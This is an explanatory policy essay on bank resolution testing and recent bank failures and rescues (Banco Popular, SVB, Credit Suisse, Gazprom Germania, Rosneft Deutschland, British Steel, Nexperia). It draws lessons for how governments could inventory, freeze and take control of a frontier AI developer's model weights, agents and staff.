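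In her July 2026 speech *Testing times require time for testing*, Smith said that a realistic test has a deadline, runs from start to finish, changes as it goes along, and involves the people who would make the decisions. She does not expect a fourth assessment before 2029–30, and wants established banks to run more of the tests themselves in the meantime. This is cheaper, but it again makes the Bank of England depend more on what the banks tell it.

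### European and American tests

The Single Resolution Board published its expectations in 2020 and gave banks until the end of 2023 to meet most of them. The expectations cover seven areas, including governance, liquidity, information systems and how easily officials could separate one business from the rest of the bank.

Each bank now also has a three-year testing programme. The Single Resolution Board's *Operational guidance on resolvability testing for banks* (2025) allows desktop exercises, walkthroughs of each step, and dry runs in which staff carry the steps out. A bank may add tests to its programme but not remove any.

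The Single Resolution Board's *Resolvability of Banking Union banks* (2026) expects testing to become the main way of assessing banks. It found that the remaining gaps were mostly in valuation, communication and separating businesses. In its 2025 guidance, the Board had postponed tests in these areas while it revised its policies, so some of the banks' weakest abilities will be among the last it tests.

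In the United States, the FDIC's 2024 rule for large insured banks also lets the agency test their capabilities. For example, it can ask a bank to show that it could quickly set up a virtual data room, a secure website where potential buyers study the bank's records.

### What an outsider needs within days

An authority can't decide how much debt to cancel until it knows roughly how much the bank has lost. In Britain, the Bank of England appoints an independent valuer, who probably knows little about the bank. The valuer relies on the bank's systems and models but chooses the assumptions, such as how far house prices will fall. The bank therefore has to be able to change several assumptions at once and show how much the estimated loss changes. In the 2024 assessment, few banks had tested whether they could do this.

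The Bank of England gave each bank three business days to hand over the documents that a new valuer would read first. Banks that had an outsider play the valuer in an exercise better understood how their systems would work in practice.

Officials also need to know what keeps each service running. The Single Resolution Board expects a bank to keep this information in a searchable "service catalogue". Suppose a bank's payments depend on a program that one subsidiary owns, an outside company hosts and six engineers maintain. An official who looks up payments should find the program, its owner, the hosting contract and the engineers' jobs. The bank should also have plans to persuade those engineers to stay and to replace them if they leave.

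### An inventory for an AI developer

No law appears to require an AI developer to keep a register like this for a takeover. The following version is an illustration.

| Item | What officials need to know | Compared with a bank's register |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the weights | The location and version of each copy, and every person or program that can read it | Harder. Photocopying a loan contract does not create a second loan, but every copy of the weights works |
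| Training checkpoints | Which saved stages of training exist, and which of them came before safety training | Harder. Training software creates and deletes them automatically |
| Code and data rights | Which code trains and runs each model, and the source of each dataset and the limits on its use | Easier for code, because programmers' tools already record every change. Harder for data, because much of it comes from websites whose owners signed no contract |
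| Computing capacity | Who owns each group of chips, under which contract the developer uses it, and what is running on it | Easier. A few suppliers provide most of it and send large bills |
| Credentials and signing keys | Which systems grant access, and who can approve software as genuine | Harder. Banks have similar keys for payments, but many of a developer's credentials last only minutes or hours |
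| Running agents and internal uses | Which AI agents are at work, what they can reach, and which of the company's own systems depend on a model | Harder. An agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, may start other agents and finish before anyone updates a list |
| Safety evaluations | Full results, with the exact model version and test software | Easy to store, but harder to use, because a result may not hold for the next version |
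| Essential staff | Who has actually shut down, restored or secured each system, and who could take over from them | Easier to list, because there are fewer of them. Harder to replace, because they may never have written down what they know |

The weights are small enough to copy easily. A model of one trillion numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A checkpoint also stores what the software needs to resume training. With a common training method, a checkpoint takes up about 12 bytes per number, or 12 terabytes for the same model. An early checkpoint may be more dangerous than the released model, because the developer had not yet trained it to refuse harmful requests.

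Engineers can recognise an exact copy of a model by its hash, a short code that software calculates from a file. But changing a single number in the weights changes the hash, and developers routinely compress models or adapt them for particular customers. The register therefore has to record which model each version came from.

An inventory of a developer's model weights can't include a copy that nobody reported. A bank can check its records against those of its borrowers and other banks, who are likely to complain if a balance is wrong, but nobody outside an AI developer has a matching record of all its weights.

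The register should identify the live systems that start agents and grant access, and include instructions for stopping each one, because even a daily list of the agents and credentials themselves would be out of date.

### AI assets in bankruptcy

Even a complete inventory would not settle which assets a new controller may use or sell. American copyright protects only works with a human author, and it is unclear whether weights that a computer calculates during training qualify. Developers therefore depend heavily on secrecy and contracts. The uncertainty also affects lenders, because a lender generally secures a claim on a registered copyright by recording it at the Copyright Office, but files with a state for an unregistered copyright or a trade secret. A lender that chose the wrong office could end up behind other creditors.

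A developer's licences can let other companies keep its model weights. Under a 1988 US law, if a bankrupt company drops a licence to its technology, the licensee can usually go on using the technology as long as it keeps paying. A cloud company with a licence to run a developer's model might be able to keep its copy this way. That would be reasonable after an ordinary insolvency, but it would defeat the purpose of a takeover meant to contain the model.

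Privacy promises can restrict what happens to user records. When the online toy shop Toysmart failed in 2000, it tried to sell customer data that it had promised never to share, and the Federal Trade Commission sued. In 2005 Congress provided for an ombudsman to advise bankruptcy courts on such sales. The genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025 with data on about 15 million people, and more than two dozen states objected to a sale without customers' consent. The court approved a $305 million sale to a non-profit that was led by the company's co-founder and promised to honour the existing privacy policy.

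Conversations with a chatbot can be private, and deleting them does not remove their influence on a model already trained on them. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, which ran a photo app, delete the face recognition models it had trained on users' pictures. A receiver could find that a developer's most valuable model faces a similar order. A good record of data rights would at least reveal this risk before the takeover.

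Evidence can also disappear during legal disputes over ownership. The proposed Won't Get Fooled Again Act would address this with preservation orders and code escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the code.

### The inventory as a target

Any list of the weights would help thieves, and an accurate inventory could also make an unlawful takeover easier. A leader who meant to ignore the courts, or a group inside the security services, could use it to seize a model before anyone had time to object.

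As a precaution, the developer could keep the list itself until a takeover begins, sending the regulator only a hash of it each week. Officials could then recalculate the hash to check whether anyone had altered the list since the last filing. This would expose a last-minute deletion, but not an entry that had been false from the start.

The developer could also destroy the list, so someone else should keep an encrypted copy. A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 can divide the key among, for example, five holders so that any three can open the file. The key is the number *a* in the equation *y* = *a* + *bx* + *cx*², and each holder gets a different point on this curve. Three points determine the curve and therefore *a*, but two points reveal nothing about *a* in the finite number system that the method uses.

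The five holders of the split key might be the developer, the regulator, a court, the legislature's auditor and a non-profit. But a government that could replace or intimidate three of them could still open the inventory, and a lawful takeover would stall if fewer than three could be reached outside working hours. Splitting the key also protects only the inventory. Computers that serve customers need the weights in usable form, so armed officials who already know where those computers are may not need the inventory.

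It may be better to prepare more thoroughly for stopping a model than for using it. An unlawful government would gain relatively little from a tested way of cutting off access, though it could use one to disable services its opponents rely on. It would gain much more from a trained official team that could run and modify the model. A lawful authority also needs a team in case the developer's staff resign, but limiting that team to existing models and denying it access to the training code would reduce the danger.

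### A weekend exercise

The best test of the inventory would be to give it to people who have never worked at the company. Beforehand, the developer could store and serve a harmless test model for several months in the same way as its real ones, while inspectors ask employees in different teams to copy and adapt it as they normally would.

The regulator would choose the date and start on a Friday evening. A team of outside engineers would receive the inventory and the powers that officials would have in a takeover. The two employees who know the systems best would not be allowed to help, and one internal database would stay offline, much like the complications in Smith's letter. The team would have to:

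- list every person and program that can read the test model, and cut off their access, within two hours;
- stop every agent using it, including any that other agents started, within 12 hours;
- find and freeze every copy and checkpoint within 24 hours;
- restore the service for one customer from a saved copy, and repeat one safety evaluation to see whether the result matches the record, by Sunday evening.

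Before the freeze, a second team would search the company's servers without seeing the inventory. Suppose the inventory lists 40 copies and the search finds 30, of which 24 are on the inventory. The inventory then includes 80 percent of the copies found in the search. If it also includes 80 percent of all copies, there are about 50 in total. The inventory and the search together account for 46 different copies, so about four are probably missing from both.

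This estimate assumes that the inventory and the search miss different copies. If both miss the same places, such as a laptop at an employee's home, the true number is higher. Officials could probably keep the service running after an insolvency with four copies unaccounted for, but if they took over the firm to contain a dangerous model, they would have to assume that somebody could still run it.

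## What happened when banks failed, 2017 to 2023

The bank failures of 2017 to 2023 are better evidence than a weekend exercise of whether officials would choose to carry out a plan when depositors are leaving and ministers are calling. An exercise can only show whether they are able to. The authorities had a plan or a preferred strategy for most of the banks, but they often did something else.

### Spain and Italy in 2017

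Banco Popular was a Spanish bank with a large stock of bad property loans. Customers withdrew billions of euros in the spring of 2017, and on 6 June the European Central Bank declared the bank was failing because it would soon be unable to pay its debts. The Single Resolution Board's 2016 plan for Popular relied on bail-in, which would not have supplied the cash the bank had run out of. The Board instead sold Popular overnight to Santander, a larger rival, for one euro.

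Popular's shareholders and the holders of about €2 billion of its subordinated bonds lost everything, while depositors and senior creditors lost nothing. The Spanish government put in no money, though Santander raised about €7 billion from its own shareholders to support the purchase. The Board had to act on a very rough valuation, which put the bank's worth between minus €8.2 billion and €1.3 billion. Investors sued, and the EU's General Court dismissed the leading cases in 2022.

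Less than three weeks after the Popular sale, the European Central Bank declared that two banks in north-eastern Italy, Banca Popolare di Vicenza and Veneto Banca, were failing. This time the Single Resolution Board declined to act, because it concluded that the banks were not important enough to the financial system for resolution to be in the public interest, so they fell under Italian insolvency law. Italy argued that an ordinary liquidation would badly damage the regional economy, and the European Commission allowed it to spend about €4.8 billion in cash and offer guarantees of up to about €12 billion. Intesa Sanpaolo, a large Italian bank, bought the healthy parts for a token price. Shareholders and subordinated bondholders took losses, but senior bondholders did not.

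The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, since one concerned financial stability and the other a regional economy. But because the banks were found too unimportant for resolution, Italy could use taxpayers' money in a way that the resolution rules would have made much harder.

### The American failures of 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had about $209 billion in assets and served mainly venture capital funds and technology companies. On Wednesday 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold most of the bonds it held for sale, at a loss of about $1.8 billion. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and were set to take another $100 billion on Friday morning, according to the Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023). California closed the bank on Friday.

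SVB had filed its first resolution plan with the FDIC only three months before it failed, and officials were still reviewing it. Under the plan, they could sell the bank whole or in parts, but the run left no time to find a buyer. The FDIC moved the insured deposits to a new bank. It promised uninsured depositors part of their money within a week and a certificate for the rest.

This arrangement lasted two days. On Sunday, New York closed Signature Bank, which had $110 billion in assets. Signature had no resolution plan because its first was not due until June. The authorities then invoked the "systemic risk exception", which let the FDIC protect all depositors at both banks, and the Federal Reserve offered new loans to banks across the country. The FDIC transferred both banks' businesses to bridge banks. It sold most of Signature's deposits and some of its loans within a week, and SVB's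 deposits and loans within two weeks.

Shareholders lost their investments, and unsecured creditors other than depositors took losses. The FDIC estimated that protecting the uninsured depositors cost $15.8 billion, including $14.2 billion for SVB. It recovers the total from other banks through a special charge.

First Republic Bank, which was slightly larger than SVB, did not fail until 1 May. The FDIC sold nearly all of it to JPMorgan Chase for $10.6 billion, and the failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $13 billion. The FDIC did not need the systemic risk exception for this sale. Every depositor became a customer of JPMorgan, which was already the largest American bank.

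The plans helped little because regulators had not had time to check whether they were reliable. The FDIC's own preparation helped more. Its staff had rehearsed using bridge banks and knew their roles, so they could set up two over a weekend.

### A British sale for one pound

SVB's British subsidiary lost about 30 percent of its deposits in five or six hours on Friday 10 March. It had about £11.6 billion in assets and provided nothing that the British financial system depended on, so the Bank of England's preferred strategy was to let it go into insolvency. The Bank of England announced that day that it would do so unless new information came to light.

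The announcement attracted buyers. The subsidiary tried and failed to sell itself over the weekend, and the Bank of England then used its resolution powers to sell it to HSBC for £1. The American parent lost its shares in the subsidiary and the capital bonds it held, and customers kept access to their money. Because SVB had turned its British branch into a separate company the year before, British officials could sell the business under their own law, as they could with Landsbanki's British subsidiary in 2008.

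### Why Switzerland set its plan aside

Credit Suisse was the largest bank to fail in these years and the only one on the international list of systemically important banks. In October 2022, after years of losses and scandals, clients were withdrawing up to 15 billion Swiss francs a day. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, spent the following months preparing a bail-in. It valued the bank twice, drafted the legal order and discussed both with the foreign authorities in the bank's crisis management group. It also cut the time it would need to start a resolution to five days, down from seven to ten. By Saturday 18 March 2023 the foreign authorities had nearly final documents.

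FINMA judged on Sunday that Credit Suisse was no longer viable because it was running out of cash, although its capital still met the legal requirements. Under the plan, the bank would have reopened on Monday with a main capital ratio of about 44 percent, roughly three times what a large bank normally holds. The government instead arranged a merger with UBS, the other big Swiss bank, and issued an emergency decree that denied both banks' shareholders a vote on the merger.

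The two options treated investors very differently. AT1 bonds, in the second row, are a type of contingent convertible bond that is supposed to absorb losses after shareholders do.

| | The prepared bail-in | The merger with UBS |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Lose everything | Get UBS shares worth CHF 3 billion |
| Holders of about CHF 16 billion of AT1 bonds | Lose everything | Lose everything |
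| Holders of other bail-in bonds | Get shares in Credit Suisse instead | Keep their bonds |
| Public support | A liquidity facility of CHF 100 billion | Two liquidity facilities of up to CHF 100 billion each, and a guarantee covering up to CHF 9 billion of losses |

By the end of March, Credit Suisse had drawn CHF 168 billion in liquidity support, all of which it later repaid, according to finanzen.ch's *Bundesgericht bestätigt Streichung von Boni für frühere CS-Kader* (2026). UBS gave up the guarantee in August. The support appears to have cost taxpayers nothing, but they carried a large risk for several months.

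Swiss officials said they preferred the merger because markets were already nervous after the American failures, and turning more than CHF 50 billion of debt into shares could have spread losses and fear to other banks. They also said customers might not have trusted a recapitalised Credit Suisse on its own, while a takeover by UBS was a simple way to reassure them by Monday morning.

Bail-in also posed an unresolved legal problem. American investors held many of the bonds, and US securities law treats exchanging bonds for shares as a sale. Credit Suisse would have had to rely on its lawyers' opinion that an exemption applied. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission doubted that a bank could prepare the necessary disclosures over a weekend.

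It is hard to know whether the Swiss authorities were right about the danger. A Swiss expert group reported that the central bank and the finance ministry had stressed the risk of a global crisis, while most of the people it interviewed thought the risk considerably less serious. But the resolution plan was clearly too narrow. FINMA had not prepared to sell Credit Suisse as part of a resolution because it thought the bank too large and complex. Such a sale could have transferred the bank to UBS and still left the shareholders with nothing.

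### The bondholders' case

The merger reversed the usual order of losses: shareholders received CHF 3 billion, while AT1 bondholders, who ranked above them, received nothing. About 3,000 investors went to court, and on 1 October 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court revoked FINMA's write-off order (*Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments*, 2025).

The bonds' terms allowed a write-off only after a "viability event". The court held that no such event had occurred, because Credit Suisse still had enough capital and the state's help provided only liquidity. It also found no statute that clearly authorised the write-off order. The government had added the power to order a write-off to an emergency ordinance on the day of the merger, and the court considered that provision unconstitutional. It has not yet decided whether the write-off must be reversed.

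FINMA and UBS both appealed. The Federal Supreme Court suspended the ruling, so the bonds remain worthless for now, according to Mondaq's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds*. The appeals were still pending in mid-October 2026, when Bloomberg published *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses*. Investors have also brought claims outside the Swiss courts. SRF's *US-Berufungsgericht lehnt AT1-Klage gegen die Schweiz ab* reports that an American appeals court rejected a claim for about $370 million in July 2026 because Switzerland had acted as a regulator and was immune. A group of Japanese investors has begun arbitration under an investment treaty.

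The government won a different case about the same rescue. It had cancelled or reduced the bonuses of about 1,000 managers in Credit Suisse's top three levels of management. The Federal Supreme Court upheld the cuts in September 2026 because the Banking Act already let the government limit pay at a large bank that receives state aid. Officials had improvised the cancellation of the AT1 bonds, which has so far not survived in court, though the Supreme Court may still uphold it. If FINMA had carried out the resolution, it could have cancelled the bonds under its ordinary resolution powers, after the shareholders had lost everything.

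### Two readings of March 2023

Jeffery Zhang argues in *Too Scared to Use* (Iowa Law Review, 2026) that the American and Swiss authorities abandoned their resolution regimes and would do so again. Part of his explanation is the familiar objection that resolution deals with one firm at a time, while a general panic calls for measures that cover every bank, such as deposit insurance or the Federal Reserve's emergency loans.

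Zhang thinks officials would hesitate even if only one bank were in trouble, because at first they can't tell whether the trouble will spread. SVB looked unusual because more than 90 percent of its deposits were uninsured, but rising interest rates had reduced the value of every bank's bonds. Well-connected investors were publicly demanding a rescue. An official who tried an untested power and failed might cause a depression, so officials chose methods that had worked before. *The Mike Tyson Theory of Financial Regulation*, Zhang's earlier summary, described living wills and Title II as unused after fifteen years, and the June 2026 article still treats Title II as untested.

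Zhang wants Congress to extend the resolution regime to firms with perhaps $25 billion in assets, so that regulators can get practice where a mistake would do less damage. The Federal Reserve needed nine months to set up six emergency lending programmes in the 2008 crisis, but in 2020 it launched thirteen in two months because it had done it before.

Zhang's argument is persuasive about incentives but fits SVB imperfectly. Title II excludes insured banks, as Zhang notes, so it could have reached only SVB's parent company, which went into ordinary bankruptcy a week after the bank closed. The parent was also too small to need a living will under the Dodd-Frank Act. SVB had instead filed the separate plan that the FDIC requires from insured banks. The FDIC eventually sold the bank more or less as that plan suggested, but added a guarantee for uninsured depositors. Zhang's remedy would also need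 more than a lower threshold, because the $250 billion limit he wants to reduce applies to living wills, not to Title II. Title II has no size limit, but few firms with $25 billion in assets would meet its test of serious harm to financial stability.

The Financial Stability Board drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the Swiss case. It considered the framework sound because the framework had given the Swiss authorities an alternative they could have carried out. It found weaknesses in how countries had applied the framework. Switzerland had no permanent law providing public liquidity in a resolution, the plan depended too heavily on bail-in, and some foreign authorities learned too little in advance. A harsh verdict was unlikely, since the Board consulted the authorities whose decisions it was reviewing and its members approved the text.

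Both sides agree that FINMA could have started a resolution that Sunday, but they disagree about whether it would have. FINMA says it would have gone ahead if the merger talks had failed, which nobody can test. The terms UBS obtained suggest otherwise, because a government with a good alternative can refuse a bad offer. Zhang recounts that UBS got the loss guarantee, the cancellation of the AT1 bonds and an exemption from competition law. UBS may have doubted that the government would use its plan, though officials may also have accepted these terms because they wanted certainty.

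The systemic risk exception requires the same votes and Treasury approval as a Title II takeover of a bank's parent company, and officials obtained them within a weekend, so complicated procedure does not explain the American decision. Authorities were also willing to use resolution powers elsewhere. They used them overnight for Banco Popular and within days for SVB's British arm, and in both cases a strong buyer took over at once. None of these authorities cancelled a large bank's debts and then reopened it on its own, as the plan for Credit Suisse required. The disagreement between Zhang and the Board will remain untested until another large bank fails without a buyer.

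### What market prices can show

Economists have also studied whether resolution reform changed what investors charge banks. Investors lend cheaply to a large bank if they expect the government to rescue it, so a credible resolution regime should raise the bank's funding costs.

In *Resolving "Too Big to Fail"* (2018), Nicola Cetorelli and James Traina compared each American bank that had to write a living will with a weighted mix of exempt banks whose funding costs had moved similarly before the rule. After the rule, the annual cost of capital at the banks with living wills rose by 0.22 percentage points relative to the mix, or about 10 percent of their total funding costs. The increase was larger at banks that had looked more systemically important beforehand. Cetorelli and Traina interpreted it as a loss of implicit government support worth about $42 billion a year.

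However, most of the increase came from the cost of equity, and shareholders had other reasons to want a higher return, such as the cost of writing living wills and the risk of forced sales. The largest banks also faced new capital rules and stress tests in the same years, and no exempt banks were large enough to compare them with.

The Financial Stability Board's 2021 evaluation of the too-big-to-fail reforms scored many countries on how far they had gone in adopting resolution powers and compared the scores with bond prices, credit ratings and other signs of expected support. It found that the funding advantage of the largest banks had shrunk since the crisis but not disappeared, though estimates of its size varied with the method. As with the American study, the effect of any one reform is hard to isolate because countries and regulators introduced several at once.

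Both studies also predate the failures of 2023, and market prices reflect what investors expect officials to do, which may be wrong. On the last trading day before the merger, Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds were worth about CHF 5 billion, less than a third of their face value, so investors expected heavy losses. But the 13 large investors the Financial Stability Board later interviewed generally said the market had expected a resolution, in which shareholders would lose everything first.

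### Lessons for a planned takeover

These plans were more useful for the information and options they provided than as instructions to follow. FINMA's valuations and the FDIC's practice with bridge banks would have been useful under several strategies, while a detailed plan for one strategy was easy to abandon. Governments planning to take over an AI developer should therefore spend most of their effort on facts that every option needs, such as where the model weights are and who can switch the models off. They should then outline at least three options: running the company, selling it, and shutting down particular models.

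Officials would probably be tempted to sell a failed AI developer, since nearly all of these banks ended up with another bank. Few companies could run a frontier developer, and most of those are its competitors. After an insolvency, a sale to one of them would keep customers supplied but leave fewer developers, just as Switzerland now has one very large bank instead of two. After a safety failure, the buyer would also acquire the dangerous model. Officials negotiating with the only bidder on a Sunday night are unlikely to insist on strong security, so the plan should specify what security a buyer must have.

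The Swiss cases suggest that the law should also authorise likely departures from the plan. If a government might need to suspend shareholders' votes, waive competition rules or cancel particular claims, the legislature should decide beforehand whether to allow this and who would be compensated. Otherwise a court may find years later that part of the takeover was unlawful.

Time pressure could be worse than in banking. FINMA had about five months to prepare, and the FDIC could correct its first decision on SVB two days later because a guarantee still protected the remaining depositors. A similar delay at an AI developer could let someone copy the model weights, and no later guarantee would recover them. The first steps, such as freezing the weights and cutting off access, should therefore be the same under every option, so that officials can take them before choosing one. An authority could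 also practise these steps on smaller developers after less serious incidents, if the law let it use them without a full takeover. This would give it some of the experience that Zhang wants bank regulators to have.

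## Taking control of firms that are not failing

Banco Popular had run out of cash when the authorities stepped in, and Credit Suisse was close to it, so their shareholders had little left to defend. An AI developer that has just built a dangerously capable model could instead have customers who want the model and shares at a record high, giving every investor a reason to fight a takeover. This is the most serious objection to using bank law as a template, because much of that law assumes that the owners have already lost their money.

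The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* names four events that could push the United States towards controlling its AI laboratories. A model could cross a widely recognised threshold, for example in cyberattacks or biology. Regulators could learn of a major training run too late. The armed forces could come to depend on a model, or a rival such as China could make a breakthrough. None of these involves insolvency, and the last two could happen without the developer doing anything wrong.

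### Where the comparison breaks down

Insolvency determines when the state can act under bank law, and it justifies leaving the owners with nothing. A law on AI developers could instead let the state act on a finding about capability and security, but that finding would not determine what the owners should lose.

Under the rule that nobody may end up worse off than in a liquidation, a state that takes over a healthy developer could have to pay for nearly the whole company. The amount depends partly on what regulators could already forbid. Suppose a developer's shares are worth $1,000 billion, of which $700 billion depends on selling its new model. If the state takes the company and shelves the model, the owners will claim the full $1,000 billion. The state could reply that a regulator was already entitled to ban the model without compensation, so the takeover itself cost the owners only $300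 billion. That argument works only if the power to ban the model existed before the takeover, which is a good reason to pass an ordinary safety law before a takeover law.

Creditors would also have a complaint, because a solvent developer that can pay them may no longer be able to if officials withdraw the product that earns its money. The state would then have caused the insolvency, and lenders would make that argument in court.

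Bank law also places great weight on continuity. Bridge companies, stays and emergency loans all keep a business running while control changes hands, but a state that takes over a dangerous developer may want to switch off the main model. The state would still need electricity, security staff and perhaps an older model for essential customers. It could not offer investors the usual consolation that the business will survive.

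Pay alone may not keep staff who object to the takeover. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, who writes as a former employee of a leading laboratory, argues that the most important researchers are often already rich and care more about the mission than about another million dollars. In its hypothetical example, a government forces a laboratory to remove a model's refusals. Staff first stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves. Three or four senior researchers then leave within a month, their teams need reorganising, and investors begin to worry about political risk. The company falls behind its competitors under government control.

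This thought experiment assumes that the government wants a leading laboratory. A government that only wants to stop a model does not need staff to work long hours, but those who leave may know how to rebuild the model.

Finally, owners who expect to lose a very valuable company have a strong motive to copy its model weights, and nobody can recall a copy once it exists. A solvent company also has the money and lawyers to delay officials while it makes the copy.

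### Two German trusteeships

Governments have nevertheless taken control of operating companies several times since 2022. Gazprom Germania, the German arm of Russia's state gas company, owned gas storage and supplied municipal utilities. At the end of March 2022, Gazprom transferred it to two Russian firms. Germany's economics ministry said that it did not know who was behind them, that it had not approved the purchase, and that the buyer had ordered the company's liquidation (BMWK 2022).

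On 4 April the ministry put the company under the trusteeship of the Bundesnetzagentur, the agency that regulates energy networks. The ministry acted under section 6 of the Foreign Trade and Payments Act, which allows orders to protect public security. According to Raue's *GAZPROM Germania under state control and now?*, a law firm's note, the order transferred the shareholders' votes to the agency. The agency could dismiss, appoint and instruct the managers, who needed its approval to deal with the company's assets. The shareholders kept their shares. In June the ministry replaced this order with one under the Energy Security Act, as the Bundesnetzagentur's *Fiduciary for Securing Energy for Europe (SEFE)* records.

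Russia retaliated in May by banning dealings with the group, and the company, soon renamed SEFE, ran into financial trouble. By November it was over-indebted with no prospect of improvement, according to the nationalisation order described in OSW's *Germany* (2022). The state's response closely resembled a bank resolution. It cut the old share capital to zero, put in €225.6 million of new capital and became the sole owner, with any compensation depending on the shares' market value, as BMWK (2022) explained. Bundesnetzagentur's *Fiduciary management of SEFE Securing Energy for Europe GmbH* notes that nobody challenged the order before the deadline.

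Germany is now selling the company. Interfax's *В Германии начали приватизацию национализированного подразделения "Газпрома"* put its value at about €6 billion in October 2026 and reported that EU rules require Germany to sell at least 75 percent by 2028. SEFE made a profit of €289 million in 2025, but potential buyers have shown little interest, according to Kommersant's *Германия начала реприватизацию бывшей «дочки» «Газпрома»*. One problem is a contract that obliges SEFE to pay for Russian gas even if it stops importing it.

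Rosneft Deutschland, which belonged to Russia's state oil company, had about 12 percent of Germany's oil-processing capacity. It partly owned the Schwedt refinery, which supplies north-eastern Germany and Berlin's airport. In March 2022 it told the ministry that it could become insolvent because banks, insurers and other partners were refusing to deal with it, even where sanctions allowed them to. The ministry wrote to reassure them. It considered a trusteeship for months and ordered one on 14 September, after signs that someone was trying to move capital out of the German companies.

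Under section 17 of the Energy Security Act, the company must operate critical energy infrastructure, there must be a concrete danger that it will stop doing its job for the public, and this must threaten the energy supply. The legal test does not mention solvency. The agency received powers for six months, much the same as those it had at Gazprom Germania.

Rosneft called this "forced expropriation", as Verfassungsblog's *Rosneft am Ende?* (2023) recounts, and sued. Germany's highest administrative court heard witnesses over several days and dismissed the case on 14 March 2023, one day before the order was due to expire. Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *Anordnung der Treuhandverwaltung über deutsche Rosneft-Töchter ist rechtmäßig* (2023), the court's press release, sets out three points that matter for a takeover on safety grounds:

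- The ministry did not have to hear the owners first, because they might have withdrawn the capital.
- Since energy supply is so important, even a fairly low probability of disruption was enough.
- The state owed no compensation. The owners kept their shares, which the trustee could not sell, and the trustee could sell other assets only to preserve the company's value.

An American court might well require the government to compensate the firm. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Supreme Court made the government compensate a company whose mine it had run for about five and a half months during a wartime labour dispute.

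The German trusteeship has also lasted much longer than six months. The ministry kept renewing it until February 2026, when it used a new provision of the foreign trade law to remove the time limit. Bundesnetzagentur's *Fiduciary management of Rosneft Deutschland GmbH and RN Refining & Marketing GmbH* explains that the trusteeship now lasts as long as EU sanctions would block the company's business and so put essential supplies at risk. Rosneft sued again, but the case is on hold, according to *Rosneft-Klage gegen PCK-Treuhandverwaltung ausgesetzt* (2026).

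In 2023 the court relied on the six-month term when it held that the trusteeship was not equivalent to expropriation under an investment treaty. That reasoning is harder to apply to an order with no end date. Michael Kellner, a Green member of parliament, argued that outright expropriation would have been legally safer (osna.fm, *Rosneft Sues German Government Over Control of PCK Refinery*).

### British Steel

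British Steel's Chinese owner, Jingye, began consulting on closing the company's Scunthorpe works in March 2025, saying the plant lost £700,000 a day. The works had the last two blast furnaces in Britain, and restarting a cold furnace is difficult and expensive. Ministers had no suitable power, so on Saturday 12 April they recalled Parliament, which passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act in one day.

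The Act let ministers direct the company and buy raw materials for it, but Jingye remained the owner. The government therefore bore most of the costs and could make only some of the decisions. It had provided £484 million in working capital by May 2026, according to Outlook India's *Why Britain's Steel Nationalisation Is Triggering A Diplomatic Row With China*. Kahawatungu's *Chinese firm seeks compensation over British Steel nationalisation* cites a National Audit Office estimate that running the plant cost the government about £1.3 million a day, and notes that Jingye's ownership limited what the government could do about the company's future.

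After talks with Jingye failed, Parliament passed a second law, which lets ministers nationalise steel companies in the public interest. It received royal assent on 15 July 2026, and the state took ownership of British Steel the next day. An independent assessor will decide what compensation, if any, Jingye gets. Jingye paid £70 million for the company in 2020 but says it invested far more. It called the government's offer "virtually zero" and said it had begun consultations under an investment treaty, according to *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. In late August, it was still demanding payment for all its losses (Arnoldi, 2026, *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international investment*).

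If the owner of a plant that loses money every day disputes its value this fiercely, the owners of a profitable AI developer surely would too. Directing a company without owning it suits a short emergency, but the interim arrangement also shows the risk of doing so for longer. British ministers spent fifteen months paying for a business whose long-term future they could not settle.

### Nexperia

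Nexperia is the closest of these cases to a healthy AI developer. The Dutch chipmaker, then owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, made simple chips that cars need in large numbers, and it was profitable when the state intervened. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch economics minister issued an order under the Goods Availability Act of 1952, a Cold War law meant to secure essential goods in an emergency. He feared that Wingtech would move technology and production out of Europe. The order let him block or reverse company decisions for up to a year, while ordinary production continued.

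The next day, Nexperia's European managers went to the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles disputes within companies. The court suspended the chief executive, who was Wingtech's founder, and soon put the voting rights in Wingtech's shares under independent management.

China responded within days by restricting exports of the chips that Nexperia finished in its Chinese factories. Honda had to suspend production at plants in China and Japan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nexperia China claims to be making chips using 12-inch wafers*. The Dutch side of the company stopped sending silicon wafers to the Chinese factories because, it said, the factories had not paid. Both governments eased their measures in November, and the minister suspended his order on the 19th, seven weeks after issuing it.

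The court's measures have lasted much longer. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber found valid grounds to doubt that Nexperia had been properly managed, ordered an investigation and kept its earlier measures in force (Evertiq, *Dutch court orders investigation into Nexperia governance*, 2026). By then the company had largely split in two. IO+'s *Nexperia parent company risks (reputational) damage* (2026) described heavy losses at Wingtech and job cuts at Nexperia.

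Nexperia's Chinese half began operating independently. In August, an executive there claimed that it had started mass production with larger wafers less than 11 months after losing its Dutch ones, according to *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang Jie, 2026), an article in the state-run China Daily. Nexperia is now seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three others for allegedly building a competing supply chain, according to *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026).

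In November 2026, Nexperia's interim chief executive still thought the company's two halves could reunite, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026). Meanwhile, the court-appointed officials planned to ask investors whether they would buy a stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

The Dutch state controlled the headquarters but not the factories in China, and those factories became a competitor in less than a year, even though they first had to find wafers, machines and customers. Somebody with a copy of an AI model's weights could run the model on rented chips the same day.

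### How much the four cases prove

Officials took control of all four companies without first proving them insolvent, and a German court upheld a test based on the danger to the public. A takeover law can therefore have a trigger that does not depend on losses.

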